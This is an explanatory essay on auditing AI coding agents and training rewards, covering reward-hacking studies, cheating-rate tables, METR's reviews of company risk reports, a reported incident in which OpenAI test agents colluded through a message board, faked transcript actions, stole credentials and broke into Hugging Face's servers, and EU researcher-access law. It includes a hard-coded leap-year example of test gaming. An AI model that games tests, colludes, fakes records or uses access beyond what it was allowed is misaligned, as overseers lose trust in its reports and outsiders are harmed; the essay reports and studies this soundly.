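Outsiders can check coding agents' work more easily than most AI work, because anyone can run the code and much of it is public. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed their tests. In public projects, agents' changes from 2025 also needed repairs more often than people's changes. Neither finding shows that rewarding agents for passing tests caused the faults, because showing that would require information from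 training.

### How tests become a reward

Many training tasks come from public repositories, which store a project's code and its history. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of agents that look for the answers, describes the usual method. Developers find an issue, such as a bug report, that someone has already fixed, and restore the code to the version before the fix. The agent gets the issue and the old code. When it finishes, the training software runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. The agent earns its reward if its version passes.

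Suppose an issue reports that a calendar program gives February 2024 only 28 days. The hidden tests check February 2023 and February 2024. An agent could submit this:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year == 2024:
        return 29
    return 28
```

The code passes both tests and earns the full reward, but it will be wrong in 2028. Passing tests this way is called special-casing. Code that returned 29 for every year divisible by four would also pass, and it would be right until 2100, which is not a leap year. Missing that exception is an ordinary mistake that people also make.

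Agents can also change or delete the tests, or make the program stop early and report success. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug and used it to write their own. The finished code works, so no test of it would reveal that the agent had looked up the fix. But the agent was rewarded for finding an existing answer, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

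Developers can remove leaked answers before training, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that this is not enough, because more capable agents may find shortcuts nobody anticipated. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests in public projects often check one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well.

### Special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

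Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and some developers complained that it tailored its code to the tests. Anthropic had described this behavior in the model's system card, a report on its safety and abilities, under the heading "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". In the company's evaluations, the model occasionally hard-coded the values needed to pass the tests, and sometimes changed the tests themselves. It usually did so after several failed attempts at a general solution. Anthropic had not caught the behavior in user testing because it was rare in normal use.

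The developer found this fault itself, unlike the makers of the hospital and sepsis scores. Users could also find it by reading the code, without outcome data, although a special case is much harder to spot in a thousand lines than in four.

Anthropic released its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. In their system card, it called the behaviour reward hacking and acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been prone to it, in a passage that Taucher (2025) quoted on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean. Anthropic also reported results on "impossible tasks", coding problems with no legitimate solution, but some of the figures were wrong. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2025), the company published the correct figures in August, in a document about a later model, and corrected the original card in September. Few outsiders could have noticed the error,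 since they did not have the underlying results.

Anthropic was still running a test of this kind in April 2026, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These problems are designed to elicit cheating, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower.

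### Cheating rates in late 2026

For its September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used another model to search training episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task. Attempts were common, but few earned any reward, and training reinforces only what it rewards. The count excludes any cheating that the other model failed to recognise.

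Two outside tests cover newer models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. The test included tasks other than writing code. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists rates for more of the models.

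The second test consists mostly of environments with a tempting shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by LessWrong user peralice (2026), reports the results.

| Test | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rewarded cheating in coding tasks during training | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.06% |
| | Earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Anthropic, attempts to cheat during training | Claude Mythos 5.1 and recent models | 20% to 28% |
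| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| peralice | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% |

The two outside tests differ on how often Anthropic's models cheat. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in one, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 in the other. A cheating rate therefore depends on the test scenarios as well as the model.

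A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, it is a good reason to look at what agents do in real projects as well.

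### Code that maintainers would accept

METR paid four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches (sets of changes to the code). Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score solutions to 500 real issues. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, wrote the patches.

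The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, because the old versions of the projects could no longer run their usual automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged (accepted) patches for only about 21%. Some of that gap comes from strict or inconsistent reviewing. To account for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of those. Adjusting for that baseline narrows the gap from 35 percentage points to 24.

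The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because they did not fix the issue, broke other code, or were badly written or ignored the project's standards. A patch with poor style may still fix the bug, so a rejection does not always mean the code failed. But METR got a similar result when it counted patches as accepted if maintainers rated them at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

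Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. Special-casing could explain this, but so could the larger number of passing patches, and METR did not look for special-casing. Among the later Claude models, Opus 4 improved mainly by producing patches whose only fault was poor quality where earlier patches would have failed the tests, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality.

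Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after reviewers comment. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems, so METR does not argue that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and all five models are now old. METR found weak evidence that test pass rates were rising faster than maintainers' approval rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the leading models.

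### Whether AI saves developers time

Test results are also weak evidence of whether an agent makes its users faster. Willison describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet they believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

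At that time, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the gap between tests and maintainers' judgement makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The trial also suggests that developers' own impressions, like people's ratings of flattering chatbots, can be a misleading measure of success.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. METR began it in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). In those results, a negative number means that AI saved time.

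| Group | Change in time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers from the first trial, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The tasks most likely to be missing are the ones where AI helps most, which is a form of selective labels. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

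METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR doubts the size of the reported speedups. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work.

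### Merges in the public record

Anyone can see the changes an agent proposed in a public repository, what reviewers wrote about them, whether the project merged them and whether someone later reversed or repaired them, so researchers don't need a hospital's records or a tax agency's cooperation. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 of these proposals, called pull requests, by agents in 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

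Outsiders can sometimes examine an AI company's own work. Epoch AI took the merged changes in OpenAI's public repository for its Codex agent and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, an engineer produced changes that would take more than 24 hours to reproduce, by the models' estimates. These estimates don't measure whether the code served its users.

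The simplest outcome to count is whether a project merged the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same repositories. But projects reject changes for many reasons, such as someone else having already fixed the bug. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed agent pull requests and inspected 717 by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

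A merge is also weak evidence of good work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. No human review is recorded for 61.4% of agent pull requests, so in many cases nobody may have looked closely at the code.

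### Repairs after the merge

Later repairs are a better outcome measure because they come from people and agents working with the code. The most detailed comparison, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in popular repositories. Most of the pull requests dated from the first half of 2025.

The researchers first looked for bug fixes that the project merged within 30 days and that edited at least one of the same files as the earlier change. They then used a language model to judge whether each fix corrected that change. One researcher checked a sample of the repairs the model had identified and found that 90% were real.

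Of the agents' changes with a full 30 days of records, 22.9% had a possible repair, but only 4.5% had one that was verified in this second step. An auditor who counted every later fix to the same file would have overstated the repair rate about fivefold.

During a period when both groups could be observed, 3.68% of agents' changes needed a verified repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the repairs came within a week. In 69.6% of cases the same agent made the repair, so the extra faults did not always mean extra work for people.

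The comparison can't show that agents write worse code for the same task. People may give agents different work, and a repository where agents are very active may also fix its bugs faster. The comparison also misses any fault that nobody notices within 30 days. If reviewers check agents' code more closely than their colleagues' code, they will find a larger share of its faults.

#### Private code and unlabelled agents

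Researchers can count an agent's work only if something identifies it, such as the name of the account that submitted it. Many developers run an agent on their own computer and submit the result under their own name. The human comparison group therefore probably contains some agent work, which would make the difference between agents and humans look smaller than it is.

If a fifth of the changes attributed to people were unlabelled agent work and needed repair at the agents' rate of 3.68%, the repair rate for people's own work would be 2.0% instead of 2.34%. The agents' rate would then be 1.8 times as high as people's, instead of 1.6 times. The correction would be smaller if developers check agent code more carefully when they submit it under their own name, which they may do.

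The effect of leaving out private code is harder to guess. Companies keep most of their software private. Some test it more thoroughly than a volunteer project could, while others rush to meet deadlines. The repair study also included only repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Reviewers on these projects may be stricter than average and catch more faults before merging.

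### A flawed reward or a weak model

Leap-year code with a special case for 2024 looks as if it was written to pass a test, while a rule that fails in 2100 looks like a simple mistake. Both would end up being repaired. But people also write hasty special cases, and a repair record does not show what an agent's training rewarded.

METR's review comes closest to the calibration test used on the hospital score. All the patches had the same recorded result, a pass, and the maintainers' verdict served as a proxy for the intended outcome. The maintainers would have merged roughly 37% of the passing AI patches and 68% of the human ones. METR cautions against comparing these rates directly because the human authors worked under different conditions. The result still shows that passing tests is an incomplete measure of what maintainers want, and a reward based only on similar tests would be incomplete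 in the same way.

Outsiders do not know whether these models' rewards had that gap. The developers may also have rewarded readable code that follows a project's standards. If so, the agents were trained on a better objective than passing tests alone but failed to meet it, and the remedy would be more training rather than a different reward.

The training tests and the weights of the other parts of the reward would establish what the agents were supposed to learn. Transcripts of rewarded episodes would show how often agents had earned reward for special cases and copied fixes. These transcripts may be the only evidence of copied fixes, because the finished code is correct.

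Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would help most. An auditor could give two copies the same issues and ask maintainers to review the patches. The review would cover only issues where both copies passed the tests, because a stronger model will also pass harder ones. If maintainers accepted fewer of the later copy's patches, training would probably have improved its test results while making its work worse. If they accepted more, the earlier faults would look more like a lack of skill.

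Anthropic had this kind of access when it trained Claude Mythos 5.1 to operate desktop software. Its staff read transcripts and noticed that some tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. Those tasks had rewarded guessing common passwords. In a separate Anthropic test, all the company's released models guessed passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways of getting around the restrictions in about 20% of runs.

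An outsider could have observed the guessing but not the tasks that had rewarded it. Anthropic then examined every environment it used for this training and found that about half either encouraged reward hacking or made it possible. The company had originally checked them with older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the shortcuts.

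## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders can see what an AI company's training rewarded only if the company lets them. In 2026 four American developers showed some of their internal models and records to METR, the evaluator that had asked software maintainers to judge coding agents' patches. METR saw far more than the researchers who audited the hospital cost score, but it had less freedom to publish. None of its 2026 assessments was designed to test a training reward against real outcomes.

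### Four companies in one assessment

METR's earlier reviews checked arguments that a company had already written. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and supplied more non-public evidence when METR asked. METR found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6.

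The evaluator METR gathered its own evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI agents.

METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

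No company could veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

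Any company could also have left partway through without METR telling the public. This is a version of the selective labels problem, because a company with a bad record has the most reason to leave. The results describe four companies that stayed to the end, so they may make the industry look better than it is.

### More access, more redactions

METR had two chances to examine Anthropic in connection with the company's next report, each with a different level of access. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers and users intend. One of its claims was that severe, widespread misalignment would very likely have been noticed.

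Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of that report. They called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

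In November METR published two documents based on much greater access. Anthropic had shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

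Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

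The November assessors saw more than the October reviewers but had to withhold most of their best evidence, while the October reviewers published everything they wrote. The subject may partly explain the difference, since a competitor would learn more from Anthropic's research methods than from its safety arguments. Still, outsiders with more access will usually see more secrets, so the public does not automatically learn more when access increases.

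### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to training pipelines and processes as well as finished models (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Evaluators would also check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. In October *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received this access for safety reviews.

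To audit a reward, an assessor needs access to training. That access would let them look for tasks like the login screens where training rewarded Claude Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords. But no assessment listed in METR's *Updates* by early November focuses on training rewards.

SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

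The point about authority is right, and more staff or money would not change it. METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August, which should help with staffing. The point about independence is harder to settle. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and sharply criticised the company's risk report, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done, but readers can't see what METR chose not to contest.

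### The Hugging Face break-in

METR's most detailed investigation looked at an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They published the results in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

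The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified security flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, the internal system they installed software from. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs.

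The benchmark's paper had led the agents to expect an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer instead of simply submitting the flags, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting a calculated flag. The flag was a proxy for hacking skill, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have counted the cheating as success.

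#### Who noticed

The first warning was an outage on 4 July, caused by the agents' heavy use of Artifactory. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, replaced the system on 6 July and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up the message board they used for the attack.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and the next day other agents broke into the company's servers. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It also asked Modal, a cloud provider, to close a customer's compromised workspace that the agents had used as a base.

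OpenAI's staff had noticed the load on their own system before the attack, but the victim finally shut the agents out. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of agents' reasoning, tools and actions during training.

#### Reconstructing the attack

The investigators relied on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

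On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how the attack worked, but not how many agents stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out its limits, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anyone. The investigators already had some of these transcripts, but the fuller set let METR calculate what share of agents took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

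METR then tested whether the records were complete. It took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. The results suggested that the agents in its sample accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, so METR estimates that it saw a bit over 90% of the activity.

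At least 96 of the surviving transcripts, about 7%, contained actions or results that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the fakes were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But METR could not rule out more skilful fakes. OpenAI had also destroyed some evidence when it replaced Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages. METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

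The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The copies analyzing the transcripts made mistakes that METR took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the summary did not make the deception clear.

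METR's broad account is still convincing because the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own timeline are consistent with each other. The motives of particular agents are less certain.

#### A motive but no training objective

The investigators could tell that the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not complete honestly. This resembles reward hacking. But ExploitGym was a test, so its score was not necessarily a reward, and the records do not show why the agents went to such lengths for it.

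Earlier training may explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If some of them earned higher rewards by sharing answers, training would have encouraged them to do it again. One OpenAI researcher also suggested that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and that they may have treated each other's messages as instructions.

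METR could not test either idea. Before the work began, it and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which asked how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained and used the main model involved, a research prototype. METR could not run new experiments on that model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

To link the break-in to a training objective, an investigator would need the training episodes from May onwards and the reward each one earned. If agents that used message boards had earned more than agents that worked alone on the same tasks, the reward would be a likely cause. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to look for another cause.

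OpenAI did its own investigation with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

#### Publication on OpenAI's terms

Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to make this much detail public. OpenAI also let the researchers in voluntarily. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word, and METR paraphrased others.

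The three researchers took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR acknowledges that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The team that audited the hospital algorithm did not face this problem, because it did not need the manufacturer's permission or goodwill.

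### Surveying a company's recorded misbehaviour

In July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to outside investigation, according to The Decoder. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

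In October METR proposed a way to tell the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Assessors would first survey the misbehaviour that a company had recorded during training, testing and internal use, then judge whether that record understated the risk.

Some of the material for such a survey already exists. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary disclosure system and included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described how the company monitors models during training and internal use, and the limits of each method. But OpenAI decides what to report under the voluntary system, so an assessor doing METR's survey would need to see the cases that the company had recorded and not published.

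The second step matters because a log of misbehaviour includes only the cases someone caught. Suppose a company's monitors have found misbehaviour in 300 of its million transcripts. Assessors then read 5,000 transcripts chosen at random, much as the IRS audits random tax returns, and find misbehaviour in six. That suggests about 1,200 cases in all, so the company's log would contain a quarter of them. The estimate is rough because it is based on six cases, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 440 to 2,600.

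Even a random sample would miss misbehaviour that left no trace in a transcript. The Hugging Face investigation also suggests that assessors would have to use AI models for much of the reading and then check how often those models were wrong.

A survey like this could reveal a wrong reward if it covered training and recorded the reward for each episode. Without the rewards, it would show how often agents misbehaved but not whether training had encouraged the misbehavior.

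### Publish the evidence or verify the claims

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their promises. Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers who investigated the break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for this because companies' claims about safety are too vague to confirm or refute. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants assessors to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

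Cotra gives three reasons. Rival companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done good work, which would make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones.

Cotra accepts that redactions rule out complete openness, but believes a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can. That seems nearly right for the attack itself, because METR published its methods, its doubts and many examples. The November assessment of Anthropic is much further from this ideal.

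Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different concern about how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. In the OpenAI visits, for example, the investigators had access from the first day, but until the third visit they had no sample that could show what share of the agents took part.

The companies also have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If an assessment explained how one company had sped up its research, others could copy the method, and AI development across the industry might outpace safety work. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it withheld excerpts of reasoning and some figures on the size of its experiments.

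These reasons are strongest for research methods and weakest for mistakes in a reward. Anthropic itself disclosed the tasks that had rewarded password guessing. An assessor could publish such findings, including the number of affected episodes, without explaining how to train a better model. Cotra's standard therefore seems realistic for reward audits, even if companies keep much of their other research secret.

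### Transcripts as a substitute for outcomes

Transcripts are enough to identify a fault when the action is wrong regardless of its consequences, such as an agent using stolen passwords. They also show failed attempts, which may have no effect on the outside world.

Outside assessors are much less effective at finding faults whose effects show up only after the transcript ends, such as bad personal advice or a bug that causes trouble months later. An assessor could read every record inside the company and still miss these faults. To find them, the company or the assessor has to collect outcomes from the people who used the system.

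Independent records are useful even when transcripts look sufficient. METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of what the agents had done to Hugging Face's servers. Agents had tried to alter the transcripts, so it was useful to check them against Hugging Face's date for cutting off access, which matched.

Outside records can also reveal incidents that a company has not disclosed. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. In May they began making some edits under a copy of an administrator's name, with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months before it became public in September. The messages were on someone else's website, so OpenAI had no right to redact them.

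## What the law lets outsiders see

In 2026 METR had access to AI companies' internal information only with the companies' permission. European and American laws give some outsiders access that a company can't simply refuse, but none gives independent researchers a clear right to see the reward used to train an AI model. EU regulators can ask a developer what its model is designed to optimise for, but they must keep confidential answers secret.

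The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers researchers the most access. It could let them connect a social media feed's ranking with what users did next. But by mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any request for a company's internal data.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies that run these services must assess the "systemic risks" the services pose, such as harm to elections, public health or users' mental well-being. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give data to researchers, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover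 for breaking the rules.

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers ask a company directly for public data, such as posts and share counts. Since October 2025, it has also let them request internal data through a longer procedure. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that procedure. The regulator handles most of these requests because most of the large companies have their EU base in Ireland.

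1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. If not, the researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company is based. The first can only give an opinion, and the second makes the decision.
3. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and can keep the data secure. It must also show that the data are necessary, that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU and that the results will be free to read.
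4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.
6. If the two sides still disagree, they can try mediation. The regulator can also end a researcher's access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, as the law firm Matheson notes.

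#### What counts as data

An outcome audit needs case-by-case records of what a system did. The detailed rules for Article 40 give examples of data researchers may request, including the content each user was shown, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Researchers could use these to check whether people who saw more of a certain kind of post later used the site differently.

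But the law never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this gap by treating data as predefined sets of anonymous totals. Such totals would be useless for an outcome audit.

The DSA also requires platforms to publish the main factors in their rankings and explain why some matter more than others. If this rule had applied in 2018, Facebook would have had to disclose that comments counted heavily, but probably not how many points each comment earned.

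#### The first requests

A team including Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect and for internal data, such as records of reported content and guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules.

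The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions, according to Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because the documents were in a language the regulator does not accept. It also said too little about its independence, data security, need for the data and plans for publication. The refusal therefore did not settle whether TikTok could keep any of the data secret.

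Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They prepared the request like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. According to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk on 16 September that none had been approved.

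In a pending request that comes close to an outcome audit, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary. Only Google has full records of this. An article from early September describes AlgorithmWatch as already using its access, but this conflicts with Weller's later statement, and AlgorithmWatch's own account mentions only a request.

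#### Enforcement

The Commission has enforced researchers' access to public data more actively. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were not giving researchers adequate access (European Commission, 2025, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). In November 2026 it accepted binding commitments from Meta, but these covered how users report illegal content and appeal Meta's decisions, not researchers' access to data.

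The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to provide public data for free, screen applications faster and stop using its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping (collecting data from web pages with software). X has six months to make the changes. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

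#### ChatGPT as a search engine

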